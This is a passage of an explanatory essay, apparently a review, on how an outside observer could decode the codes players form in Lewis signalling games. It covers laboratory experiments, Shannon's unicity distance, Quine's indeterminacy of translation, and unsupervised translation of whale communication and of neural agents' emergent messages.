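
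### Two states, unequal states and three states

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues returned to games in which both players want the same outcome. They ran 20 sessions with students at the University of California, Irvine, again with six senders and six receivers in each, but players saw only the results of their own pairs. Ten sessions had two states and two runs of 60 rounds, with new symbols and different state probabilities in the second run. Players knew that the probabilities might change but had to learn them from experience. The other ten had three equally likely states and a single run of 60 rounds. Players received $7 for turning up, plus $4 for each success and $1 for each failure in two randomly chosen rounds per run.

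| State probabilities | Runs | Signalling system | Pooling | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

With two equally likely states, most players followed a common code by round 30, as the theory predicts. Most of these codes were imperfect, partly because some players did not adopt them. One sender used the same signal in both states even though all the receivers treated the two signals as different.

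When one state had a probability of 0.7, receivers in the seven successful runs were right about 90 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds. In the eighth run, they ignored the signals, always chose the common state and were right about 70 per cent of the time. When the probability was 0.9, half the runs failed. In two of the three runs that the table lists under "neither", receivers tended to choose the common state whatever the signal, which is close to pooling.

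These two treatments fall on either side of the threshold of 0.78 to 0.79 that Hofbauer and Huttegger calculated, and their results differ in the direction they would predict. The evidence is weak, though, because if the probabilities made no difference, five failures among 16 runs would still split at least this unevenly, in this direction, about one time in seven. Bruner and colleagues also point out that players met the rare state less often and so had less practice with it. At 0.9, a sender would see it only about six times in 60 rounds.

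The three-state game fitted the predictions worst. Bruner and colleagues expected most runs to reach a signalling system and some to end in partial pooling, but only three reached a signalling system and none ended in partial pooling. The players may have run out of time, since every run had a higher success rate in its last ten rounds than in its first ten. In Bruner and colleagues' simulations of the set-up, urn learners took an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95 per cent of the best possible score with two equally likely states, and 43,993 with three. People learn much faster, but also seem to find three states much harder than two.

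According to Bruner and colleagues, groups with three states settled quickly on signalling systems in the earlier experiments with partial common interest, but these groups had a complete record of play and signals with salient meanings. This better information might have made up for some of the difficulty. People can also end up in partial pooling. In *The Effect of Message Space Size on Learning and Outcomes*, Blume, DeJong and Sprinkle found a significant amount of it in games with three messages and more in games with four, although full signalling was the most common result in both.

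### Could an outsider have guessed the codes?

Neither team asked outsiders to interpret the signals. The experiments do provide some evidence on whether different groups would choose the same code.

Bruner and colleagues used @ and ! as the states and # and % as the signals in the first run of a session. In the second run, the states were $ and ~ and the signals were * and ^. They chose symbols with no natural order, shuffled them on the screen and had players click with a mouse. Players could still have relied on the American keyboard, where the symbols from the first run appear in the order !, @, #, % from left to right, to match ! with # and @ with %. Bruner and colleagues checked individual runs for this and found that different groups had paired the signals and states differently.

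Bruner and colleagues' check shows that groups did not all adopt the same code. But they do not report how many groups chose each code, so groups may still have tended to favour one. If 70 per cent of groups chose the same pairing, an outsider who knew of the tendency would be right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers would need about 47 groups that had reached a signalling system with the same symbols to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Bruner and colleagues had 15 successful two-state runs, divided between two sets of symbols. The three groups that played Blume's basic game with scrambled symbols provide even less evidence, because they would all arrive at the same code a quarter of the time by chance.

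An outsider could still look for clues that the experimenters had missed. The symbols @ and % have loops, while ! and # are mostly straight strokes, so some players might have matched them by shape. Crawford warns that it can be hard to stop people from "smuggling a common language into the laboratory". Scrambling the symbols is safer than choosing ones that look neutral, because it prevents players from coordinating on a resemblance even if they all notice it.

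Removing salience makes the experiment cleaner because any success must then come from what the players learned during the game. It also makes the code harder to decode for an outsider, who did not share that experience and can no longer rely on common associations. With scrambling, six senders who agree perfectly on a code may choose different symbols for the same state, so an outsider watching their screens would have to study each sender separately or obtain the translations.

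An observer who knows how often each state occurs can still work out the code by counting signals. In a successful run with state probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the observer would reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the correct code after about 15 messages, which six senders produce in three rounds. With a state probability of 0.9, about four messages would be enough, but half of those runs had no signalling system.

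An observer could have suspected that something was wrong in three of the four runs that failed. Bruner and colleagues give the proportions for the last ten rounds of each failed run, when the six senders sent 60 messages. With a perfect code, the senders would have used the common state's signal about 54 times, give or take two or three. The proportions imply that the more frequent signal appeared 40, 45 and 48 times in those three runs.

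In the fourth, the more frequent signal made up 58 or 59 of the 60 messages, which is harder to distinguish from a perfect code where the rare state happened to occur a few times fewer than expected. The senders used that signal every time the common state occurred and three-quarters of the time in the rare state. Bruner and colleagues write that the players would have done better to switch to pooling, but on these figures a receiver would have done worse by ignoring the signals, because the other signal appeared only in the rare state. An observer who matched signals to states by frequency would have read both signals as the receivers did, but over the 60 messages would have been right only once or twice more than someone who always guessed the common state.

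## What an observer gains from seeing actions and rewards

A spy who follows Revere can work out a full lantern code in two nights, because Revere names a state in each warning. Most actions are less explicit. If the spy saw only that Revere rode north-west, he would have to infer the destination, and his answer would depend on how well he knew the roads and how sensibly he expected Revere to choose between them.

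### From a walk to a goal

Cope and McBurney (2025) study this kind of inference in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*. Their motivating example is an infant who hears adults talk about things out of sight. Their game takes place on a grid. The speaker sees which square is the goal and sends a message. The listener sees the message and its own position, then walks. Both players gain 1 when the listener reaches the goal and lose 1 for every time step before that. The observer sees the message and the listener's moves, but not the goal or the starting square.

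Suppose an observer watches a game on a grid of four columns and four rows, and records the message 0011 followed by the moves "right, right, up". A listener trying to reach the goal quickly does not walk into walls, so it cannot have started in the two rightmost columns or the top row. That leaves six possible starting squares. Moving two squares right and one up from each gives six possible goals, down from 16, all in the two rightmost columns and the top three rows.

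If 0011 always stands for the same square, that square must be a possible goal of every walk that follows the message. Two more walks, invented for illustration, are enough to find it. Columns are numbered from the left and rows from the bottom.

| Moves after 0011 | Possible goals for this walk | Goals that fit all walks so far |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, up | columns 3–4, rows 2–4 | columns 3–4, rows 2–4 |
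| left, down | columns 1–3, rows 1–3 | column 3, rows 2–3 |
| up, up | any column, rows 3–4 | column 3, row 3 |

Walks that start at the edge of the grid are the most useful. If a listener starts in column 1 and moves right twice, the goal is in column 3 or further right. If another starts in column 4 and moves left once, the goal is in column 3 or further left. To identify a goal in the middle of the grid, the observer needs walks from all four edges, though a walk from a corner counts for two. If starting squares are random, this takes about seven walks on average, or about five for a goal in a corner. This works even if all the goals are equally common, in which case, by the relabelling proof, the messages alone would reveal nothing.

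### What the observer has to assume

The method assumes that the players act optimally, so the observer can treat each move as a step towards the goal. If the pair were still learning and the listener misread the message, the goal might not be among the six squares. One such walk could permanently remove the correct answer from the intersection.

The observer must also know the size of the grid, what each move does and what the players are rewarded for. If he could tell the four moves apart but did not know which was "up" and which was "right", he could be left with eight versions of the code, one for each way of rotating or reflecting a square grid.

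Even with both assumptions, several strategies may be optimal. Suppose this time that the observer sees only the listener's first move, to the right from the bottom left corner. If the listener always covers the vertical distance first, the goal must be in the bottom row, which leaves three squares. If it may take any shortest route, the goal could be anywhere in the other three columns, which leaves 12. An observer who wrongly assumes the first habit may exclude the true goal. Cope and McBurney explain that checking every optimal strategy may take too much computation, while leaving some out risks missing the one the players use.

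Speakers can also differ in what their messages are about. One might say "go up" and another "go to tile 9". On a 5 × 5 grid, the first kind of code needs four messages and the second needs 25, so no relabelling turns one into the other. If an observer assumed that "go up" named a square and intersected the possible goals, he would eventually have none left, because the same message goes with many goals. (In this game the speaker could not in fact give directions, because it does not see where the listener is.)

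### A decoder that learns the code

Listing every possibility works only in small environments, so Cope and McBurney also trained a neural network to do the decoding. They first trained two other networks. One was given both the goal and the listener's position and learned to play the game well. The other learned to predict without error the position that follows each move.

The decoder then estimates the goal from the message, and the starting square from both the message and the moves. A simulation plays the game from these estimates and compares the trained player's moves with the recorded ones. Training adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference. The decoder never receives the true goals. Because its estimate of the goal depends only on the message, the same goal must fit all the walks that follow that message, which is roughly equivalent to intersecting the sets.

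On a 5 × 5 grid, the decoder identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly. It was one step off for another 12 and two steps off for the last. It was therefore exactly right 48 per cent of the time and within one step 96 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent and about 17 per cent for blind guessing. Even when it decoded a message incorrectly, it placed the goal in roughly the right part of the grid.

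This is well above chance, but the simpler method would have done better on a grid of this size. With random starting squares, about a thousand walks would almost certainly identify all 25 goals by intersection. The decoder trained on about ten million walks (20,000 steps with batches of 512) and still missed half the goals. A learned decoder would be more useful in environments too large for listing, but Cope and McBurney have not yet tested it in one, and they describe their results as preliminary.

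The test was also easier than decoding a real convention. The walks came from the same trained player that the decoder used in its simulations, so the decoder started with the right strategy. Cope and McBurney also assigned the messages themselves and gave each square a different one. Players who had learned their own code might have used one message for two squares, as many of the urn learners did, and intersecting the possible goals would then fail.

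### When both players succeed with different codes

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that two players can succeed every time while understanding the signals differently, so an observer can't infer a shared understanding from their success alone.

In their game the sender and receiver are in separate environments. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver hears the signal and opens or closes a switch, which the sender can't see. Each colour has one correct switch position, and both players gain 1 if the receiver chooses it and lose 1 otherwise. The receiver never sees the light, and neither player knows which position goes with which colour. They share only the signal and the reward. The players take turns in the two roles and learn by adding up rewards, much like the urn learners. Each keeps separate totals for the signals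 it sends and the signals it receives.

Suppose that red requires an open switch and green a closed one, and that players A and B have settled into these habits:

| Player | Sends for red | Sends for green | On hearing "ba" | On hearing "du" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ba | du | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| B | du | ba | opens the switch | closes the switch |

When A sees red and sends "ba", B opens the switch. When B sees red and sends "du", A opens the switch. They also choose the right act for green in both directions, so the pair never fails. But A sends "ba" for red and closes the switch on hearing "ba", which is the wrong act for red. B has the same mismatch with "du".

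The game does not correct a conflict between how a player sends and how that same player acts, because each player's sending has to fit only the other player's acting. A player who knew that red requires an open switch could notice the conflict, but these players do not know the rule.

With two states, each direction can settle on either of two codes, so the two directions should match about half the time. Kondylidis and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds each, and by the end the pairs earned the maximum reward. In 51 per cent of rounds on average, the receiver's act differed from the one the sender would have chosen on hearing its own signal. They report a complete match in 40 per cent of runs and a complete mismatch in another 40 per cent, but the spread of scores in the paper suggests that both figures were closer to half. If the two directions settle independently,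 a game with three states would produce a full match in only one run in six.

Kondylidis and colleagues then added a third player to each pair. Suppose C joins A and B from the table. On hearing "ba", C should open the switch if A sent it and close it if B did, but C acts without regard to who is speaking. If A and B keep their habits, C can understand only one of them, and only one of them can understand C. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward across all runs was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and random acts would earn 0. Groups that began with a matching pair recovered fully, so the losses came from groups that began with a mismatched pair.

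Groups that began with three players rarely had the mismatch, which affected only 2 per cent of their rounds. Their average reward was 0.99, and a fourth player could join without lasting harm. To see why the mismatch was rare, suppose that three players, A, B and C, all understand one another. A and B both send signals to C, who acts on each signal in only one way, so A and B must use the same signal for each light. B and C must also match, because both send signals to A. All three therefore use the same signals, so A, who acts correctly on B's signals, would also act correctly on its own.

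The argument fails if two of the three never play together. Kondylidis and colleagues tried this and found the mismatch in half of all rounds, although the groups earned nearly the maximum reward. Once everyone could play together, the average reward fell to about 0.7 and stayed there. Four players in two groups, who could play only with members of the other group, had the same problem. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared code requires at least three players and that every player must be able to play with every other.

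The second condition seems stricter than necessary. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that a larger population could rely on a core of three players who all succeed with one another. Any player who then succeeds with one of the three, as both sender and receiver, must share their code, even without having played with the other two.

### What is there to decode?

An observer who sees the lights, the signals and the switches can decode the mismatched pair completely, but has to keep track of who sent each signal because each player sends in a different code. "Ba" means red when A sends it and green when B does. If the observer pools the two players' messages, "ba" goes with each colour half the time, as it would if the senders chose signals at random. A dictionary that lists one meaning for each signal will be wrong for one of the players.

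Decoding A's messages would not teach the observer how to talk to A. If he learned that A sends "ba" for red and then sent "ba" to A when the light was red, A would close the switch and both would lose.

Skyrms's measure puts numbers on this difference. The version of it in the lantern example gave the information that a signal carries in favour of one state. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains how to get the total amount of information about states. It is the average over all the states, weighted by their probabilities once the signal is known:

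Σ Pr(state | signal) × log₂ [Pr(state | signal) / Pr(state)].

Replacing states with acts gives the information a signal carries about what the receiver will do. If both colours are equally common, "ba" carries one bit about the light when the observer knows who sent it and zero bits otherwise.

The two amounts can also differ for a single signal. With a perfect code for three equally likely states, two lanterns carry about 1.58 bits about the troops. But if all Revere does is saddle his horse when he sees any lantern, two lanterns raise the probability of that act from 2/3 to 1, so they carry only log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, about the act. The amounts differ by one bit because his act doesn't depend on whether the troops come by land or by sea.

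Godfrey-Smith doubts that information about acts can be what a signal means to its receiver, because the receiver has little use for being told how likely its own acts are. An outside observer does have a use for it. A spy who wants to know whether Revere will ride tonight needs information about Revere's acts, even if he never learns what the sexton saw.

The measure does not depend on whether the players succeed. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that a signal carries the same information about states even if the receiver always responds with the worst possible act. Martínez also objects that the calculation leaves out the players' payoffs. Shea and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of meaning, functional content, which exists only when learning, evolution or some other selection process maintains the players' habits. A signal's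 functional content is the state or states in which acting on it brings the benefits that sustain those habits. A vervet monkey's snake call means "snake", even if most calls are false alarms, because running for the trees helps when there is a snake.

By this standard, the signals in the mismatched pair still have meanings. "Ba" from A means red because opening the switch when the light is red earns the reward. To find a signal's functional content, an observer needs to know the rewards as well as the states and acts.

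False signals raise a related problem. If a tired sexton sometimes hangs two lanterns when the troops go by land, a record of lanterns and troop movements will show that two lanterns usually mean "sea" and occasionally "land". The observer needs some standard other than the record to call the second use a mistake. *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch 2014) takes as its standard the information the signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. An observer can apply this standard only if the code is already close enough to such an equilibrium for him to tell which one is nearest.

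### Reports and commands

Lewis noticed that a simple signal can be read as a report about the state ("they are coming by sea") or as a command to act ("warn of an attack by sea"), and even a perfect record of states, signals and acts does not show which reading is right. According to *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025), Lewis based the distinction on who has to deliberate. In his example, the signal is a report if the sexton passes on what he saw and leaves Revere to decide what to do, and a command if the sexton makes the decision and Revere carries it out.

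Simon Huttegger built this into a game with two kinds of danger. In Chen's illustration, one animal sees a predator overhead, and the other has to hide without stopping to think. When a predator is nearby but not yet a threat, the other animal has time to choose a good tree. The signal for the immediate threat counts as a command, and the signal for the nearby predator counts as a report. An observer could perhaps tell them apart by how long the receiver hesitates. Chen reports the linguist Michael Franke's objection that field linguists do not decide whether a sentence is a command by checking whether anyone deliberated.

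Kevin Zollman objected, for a different reason, that both of Huttegger's signals identify the state and the act perfectly, whereas a report should carry full information only about the state and a command only about the act. He proposed a game with two receivers who must always act differently from each other. Suppose two riders must take different roads, and the troops' route determines which rider takes which road. The sexton could show both riders the same signal for the troops' route and let each work out his own road, or he could show each rider a signal for the road that rider should take.

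With two equally likely routes, the shared signal carries one bit about the troops' route and, averaged over the two riders, zero bits about the road a rider will take. The separate signals carry zero bits about the troops' route and one bit about the rider's road. An observer who saw only the messages could tell which system was in use on the first night by checking whether both riders received the same signal, but he would not know what the signal meant. The zero for the separate signals holds only if the observer ignores which rider received each one, since a rider who knows the system can work out the troops' route from his own instructions. As with the mismatched pair, an observer has to keep track of the players to get this information.

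Some signals express an intention rather than a state of the world. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, distinguish games in which an act has to suit the world from games in which two people's acts have to suit each other. For example, if two friends want to spend the evening together, one might signal "ballet" to tell the other where she intends to go. An observer who compared such signals with the weather or the movements of troops would find no correlation, even if the friends coordinated every time.

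Chen's own model shows how players might mark the difference between a report and a command. The sender sees two features of the world, and the receiver sees a third. In half the cases the second feature alone determines the right act, while in the other half the receiver must combine it with the third. Each message has two parts. In some successful codes, one part shows which kind of case it is and the other gives the second feature. The first part then works like a marker of whether the message is a command or a report.

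Both parts of the message had fixed meanings in only about a third of the simulated runs that reached a perfect code. In the rest, at least one part had no fixed meaning, and the receiver had to read the two together. An observer could decode these messages as wholes but not part by part.

Chen accepts that a critic could describe the tidy codes differently, with the supposed marker reporting the first feature. Every message would then be a report, and the game would contain no commands. Both descriptions fit every state, message and act.

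### Quine's objection

Quine argued that translation always faces this problem. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language with only its speakers' behavior as evidence. When a rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai", the linguist may write down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" would fit the occasion equally well. Quine thought either choice could be made to fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, with suitable adjustments to the rest of the translation.

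Quine's claim goes further than the spy's difficulty with the lanterns. As *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* explains, he meant that there is no fact about which of the rival translations is correct, rather than that meanings are hard to discover or that our evidence is always incomplete. Donald Davidson later asked how an interpreter could build a complete theory of a speaker's language, but the indeterminacy remains in his account too, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*.

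Pagin (1995) reads Quine as moving from a premise about knowledge to a conclusion about what exists. The premise is that people learn a language entirely from cues that others can also observe. The conclusion is that nothing beyond those cues could make one translation right and another wrong. The lantern game suggests caution about this step, because a fact can exist even when a given kind of evidence doesn't reveal it. A spy who sees only the lanterns cannot choose between six codes, yet the sexton is using just one of them.

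Quine could answer that the spy's evidence is incomplete, whereas his linguist may use everything the speakers do or would do. This is a fair answer, and the signalling games do not refute it, but they make it less important for decoding. Godfrey-Smith describes Lewis's model as a reply to Quine's scepticism about meaning. In that model, a signal gets its meaning from how it connects the sender's observations with the receiver's acts. "One lantern means land" and "one lantern means sea" predict different connections, so someone who sees the troops or follows Revere can find out which is right.

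A change in the situation can help an observer choose between some of the remaining rival translations. Suppose a fisherman also watches the belfry and moves his boats whenever he sees two lanterns. "Warn of an attack by sea" is then a poor translation, because the fisherman warns nobody, while "they are coming by sea" explains what both men do. Other rivals would remain after this test, and Quine would expect some to remain after any test. But a British spy could use either of two translations that fit everything the players did and still know, every night, where the troops were going and what Revere would do.

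## Translating the codes of neural networks without a dictionary

An observer who saw only the messages in the lantern game had little to work with, because the sender sent one of three signals each night and no signal depended on the one before. Messages in a language or a cipher, and in many of the codes that neural networks develop, have parts, some of which often occur together while others never do. An observer who knows the subject well enough to expect these patterns can use them to work out meanings without seeing any states or acts. Codebreakers have long done this with letters, and researchers have recently tried it on the messages of artificial agents, using software built to translate between human languages.

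A code built from parts also leaves the observer with less to work out. For example, a code might cover 100 states, each pairing one of ten places with one of ten times of day. If every state has its own signal, there are 100! possible codes, and identifying one takes about 525 bits. If each message is a symbol for the place followed by one for the time, there are only 10! × 10! possible codes, and identifying one takes about 44 bits. Each symbol also appears ten times as often as a separate signal would.

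This structure does not tell the observer what any symbol means. If all 100 combinations are equally likely and each message is independent of the last, the relabelling argument applies to both the places and the times, and all 10! × 10! codes remain equally likely. The observer has to get the 44 bits from knowing that some combinations or sequences are more common than others.

### How much text it takes to break a cipher

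In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another and keeps to the same replacements throughout. This is a kind of signalling system, with the true letters as states, the written letters as signals and the key as the code. The codebreaker sees only the signals but knows that the message is in English. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), worked out how many letters the codebreaker needs before only one key makes sense. With modern estimates for English, the calculation goes like this:

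1. There are 26! keys, so identifying one takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits.
2. A string of *N* letters chosen at random carries 4.7 bits a letter, so there are 2^(4.7*N*) such strings. English text carries only about 1.5 bits a letter, because each letter depends so much on its neighbours, so only about 2^(1.5*N*) of the strings read as English.
3. The difference of 3.2 bits a letter is the redundancy of English. A wrong key therefore turns the cipher into readable English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2*N*).
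4. The expected number of wrong keys that give readable English is 2^(88 − 3.2*N*), which falls to one when *N* is 88/3.2, or about 28 letters.

Shannon called this length the unicity distance. In general it is about H(K)/D, where H(K) is the uncertainty about the key and D is the redundancy per letter.

The figure of 28 is approximate. Shannon put the redundancy at 0.7 decimal digits a letter, or 2.3 bits, which gives 38 letters. (His summary gives about 30, but it puts the logarithm of 26! at about 20 decimal digits, when it is 26.6.) The estimate is lower if we allow for the fact that a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, puts the average number of different letters in a 30-letter message at 14. The codebreaker then needs only about 60 bits of the key to read the message, and with a redundancy of 2.7 bits a letter the estimate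 falls to 22 letters. Shannon made a similar correction and arrived at 27. He reported that in practice ciphers of 30 letters nearly always had one solution, while it was usually easy to find several for ciphers of 20.

He also worked through one cipher letter by letter. It shifted every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, so there were only 26 keys, and the hidden text was "creas", from the middle of "increases". After three letters, four candidates were still fairly probable. After four, the wrong candidate, "pern", had a probability of 63 per cent, and the correct one, "crea", had 37 per cent. The fifth letter was enough to identify the correct text. The formula predicts a distance of less than two letters, which is too low because much of the redundancy of English appears only in longer stretches.

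A cipher can have a unique solution that is hard to find. In December 2020, David Oranchak, Jarl Van Eycke and Sam Blake broke a 340-symbol cipher by the Zodiac killer that had gone unsolved for 51 years. *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* (von zur Gathen, 2022) puts the cipher's unicity distance between 80 and 152 symbols, which means the text was long enough to support only one reading. That is a good argument that theirs is right.

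### What stays hidden however many messages there are

Shannon showed that when all the keys of a substitution cipher are equally likely, the ciphertext alone reveals only the pattern of repeated letters. A four-letter word with the pattern ABBA could be "noon", "deed" or "peep", and a codebreaker can prefer one of them only because of what he already knows about English. If every string of letters were equally likely, the language would have zero redundancy and the unicity distance, the amount of ciphertext needed to identify the key, would be infinite. The same is true of the lantern game when its states are equally common and independent.

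Unequal frequencies add a little redundancy. With states at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it comes to about 0.1 bits a night. Shannon proved that, in ciphers of this kind, messages cannot reduce the uncertainty about the key by more than their total redundancy, so a spy who needs 2.58 bits must expect to watch for at least 26 nights. (This is a minimum, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 by counting signals took about 120 nights.)

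An observer can learn much more from the order of the states. Suppose the British army stays home one night, moves by land the next and by sea the third, then repeats the cycle. The spy has heard about this routine but doesn't know where in it the army is. He sees a dark belfry, then one lantern, then two, then darkness again. The fixed order rules out three of the six possible codes. Darkness, one lantern and two lanterns could still stand for home, land and sea; land, sea and home; or sea, home and land. Two nights are enough to narrow the codes to these three, and watching for a whole season won't narrow them further, because moving every state one place along the cycle fits what he saw equally well.

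If the routine is instead home, home, land, sea, land, sea, each state still takes up two nights in six, so counting signals doesn't help. But "home" is the only state that ever comes twice in a row, and "land" always follows the pair. If the spy sees two dark nights, then one lantern, then two lanterns, he can tell that darkness means "home", one lantern means "land" and two mean "sea". Any four consecutive nights are enough, because each of the six starting points in the routine produces a different pattern of repeats.

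The general rule is that a messages-only observer can recover a code only up to the symmetries of what the messages are about. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging the states that leaves every sequence of states exactly as probable as before. If the spy knows that each state has its own signal, the number of codes he can never tell apart equals the number of symmetries:

| How the three states follow one another | Codes left after unlimited messages |
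|---|---|
| independent and equally likely | 6 |
| home, land, sea, repeated | 3 |
| home, home, land, sea, land, sea, repeated | 1 |

Real subjects rarely have exact symmetries, but they have many near ones. If two states occur in almost the same circumstances, a decoding that swaps their signals makes the record only slightly less probable, and an observer may need an enormous number of messages to rule it out. The observer must also understand the subject correctly. A spy who believed the army still followed the six-night routine after it had dropped it would be confident in a wrong decoding.

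### A theory of translation without paired texts

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) extend this kind of reasoning to whole languages in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They work with Project CETI, which studies sperm whale communication, and ask whether anyone could translate it into English without any examples of utterances paired with their meanings.

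They define a correct translation as the one that a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. A translator is a function *f* that turns each source text *x* into an English text, with a different English text for each *x*. The learner has a set of possible translators, one of which is assumed to match the mermaid's, and a sample of *m* source texts. It also has a prior, ρ, which gives the plausibility of any English text as a translation. The learner picks the translator that makes the translations most plausible taken together, by maximising the product

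ρ(*f*(*x*₁)) × ρ(*f*(*x*₂)) × … × ρ(*f*(*x*ₘ)).

Ordinary English text would be a poor prior here, since it covers topics whales do not talk about, such as smartphones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using a language model prompted with a description of the animals. GPT-3 assigned a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of a calf nursing from its father. Knowledge like this can expose a consistent mistake. A translator that always turned "reef" into "ocean basin" would produce fluent sentences for a while, but it would eventually report many sea turtles at the basin, to which GPT-3 assigns a very low probability.

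Goldwasser and colleagues prove how well the method works in two simplified models of language. In the knowledge-graph model, every sentence states a link between two things, such as which animal eats which. They illustrate it with three Welsh sentences:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

The learner knows that, in English, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). The word *bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, so it means "shark", the only one of these animals that eats its own kind. The shark's other prey is salmon, so *eog* is salmon, and *bennog*, which salmon eat, is herring. Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the Welsh sentences would form a chain of only two links, and *siarc*, *eog* and *bennog* could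 be either shark, salmon and herring or salmon, herring and mysidacea.

The model assumes that the code is compositional, so the learner has to match words and not whole sentences. It also allows the two languages to disagree about the facts. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the share of sentences that the learner gets wrong is at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

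Here *n* is the number of things English can mention, *r* the number the source language can mention, and *d* the average number of links each thing has. The agreement α runs from 0, when the two languages' facts are unrelated, to 1, when they coincide. More source sentences shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the first, which covers ambiguities like the food chain that fits in two places.

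A richer language, meaning one with more links per word, makes the first term smaller. The learner needs log *n* bits to choose a word's translation from *n* candidates, and each link the word has to other words can help rule out a wrong candidate. The ratio of log *n* to *d*, the number of links per word, resembles Shannon's ratio of key to redundancy. Goldwasser and colleagues also ran simulations with ten English nodes and up to nine source nodes, in which translation became more accurate as the source language grew.

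The theorem's guarantee is of little use for small languages, such as a code with a few dozen words. The constants in its full version can be used to calculate the best case, with perfect agreement, unlimited sentences and the most favourable density of links. Even then, the upper limit on the error stays above 100 per cent until the source language has about 3,500 nodes. The simulations suggest that the method can do better than this.

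Their common-nonsense model assumes no structure in the source language at all. A random fraction α of texts is nonsense in both languages, and speakers of neither ever produce it. A short calculation shows why this helps. A translator that gets a share ε of the texts wrong makes about ε*m* mistakes in *m* texts, and each mistake has a chance α of coming out as nonsense. The translator escapes detection with a probability of about e^(−αε*m*). If the learner starts with |Θ| translators, all those with an error rate well above

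ln |Θ| / (α*m*)

will probably have produced some nonsense. The bound that Goldwasser and colleagues prove has this form, except that *m* cannot count for more than the number of different texts in the source language. For a translator with as many possible keys as a substitution cipher, and 10 per cent nonsense, this estimate gives about 6,100 texts for an error rate of 10 per cent.

### Why small signalling games do not qualify

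The lantern game violates almost all of these assumptions. Its signals have no parts, so there are no links between them. Its states are independent and equally likely, so any sequence of them is as plausible as any other, and no wrong code ever leads to nonsense. That amounts to setting α to zero, which makes both bounds infinite.

Other signalling games could have longer messages and still not meet the theory's assumptions. The main theorems assume that every text has a different translation, which rules out pooling, though Goldwasser and colleagues sketch an extension to translators that lose information. The knowledge-graph model also requires each part of a message to keep its meaning. In Chen's simulations of two-part messages, about two-thirds of the perfect codes didn't meet that condition. If an experimenter chooses the states at random, knowledge of the world doesn't help predict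 which ones will occur together.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss how to tell whether a translation made without paired texts has succeeded. Millions of fluent and consistent translations would be a good sign. But if the translated texts match the prior closely, an observer could predict what comes next even if the translations are wrong. They describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. This could happen if the subject matter were exactly symmetric, so that each translated sentence was fluent but about the wrong thing.

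### Captions for messages about photographs

Goldwasser and Paradise from the whale study then worked with Levy and others on codes that neural networks had formed from scratch. Their paper, *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025), reports what was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to translate such a code without paired examples.

The sender saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols, each from a set of 64, and an end marker. The receiver had to pick the photograph out of ten. The photographs came from MSCOCO, a public collection of about 117,000 everyday scenes with five English captions each. People have labelled the objects in the scenes using 80 categories, such as giraffes, and 12 supercategories, such as animals. The agents never saw the captions, but their shared vision network had already learned from ImageNet, where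 people have sorted photographs into named categories. The agents therefore probably began with distinctions that suit English words.

Levy and colleagues ran four versions of the game, which differed in the nine wrong photographs (the distractors). If the target showed a giraffe, these were the rules:

- In the random game, the distractors could be anything, such as a fire hydrant.
- In the inter-category game, each came from a different category, none of them giraffes. Photographs often contain several objects, so the scenes could still overlap.
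- In the supercategory game, they showed members of the same broad group, such as cows.
- In the category game, they all contained giraffes.

They trained five pairs of agents in each version and translated three of the resulting codes. The translation software first learned English from a large body of text. It then learned to process the agents' messages and English captions in a single network, with nothing to indicate which caption belonged to which message. In the last stage, it learned to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words and to translate sentences into the other language and back, adjusting itself until it recovered the original.

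The round trip alone cannot detect consistently swapped meanings. If the software always confused the agents' words for "zebra" and "elephant" with each other, it would still return to the original sentence. It can learn the right pairing only because captions about zebras differ from captions about elephants in frequency and in what else they mention.

Levy and colleagues judged the English output with several measures. BLEU calculates what proportion of a translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference text. It combines these proportions, lowers the score if the translation is too short, and gives 100 for a perfect match. They compared each translation with the five captions for its photograph and kept the highest score. The CLIP score uses a network trained on images and text that represents both as vectors. It measures how close the translation's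 vector is in direction to the photograph's.

| Source of the messages | Receiver's accuracy with ten photographs | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category game | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |
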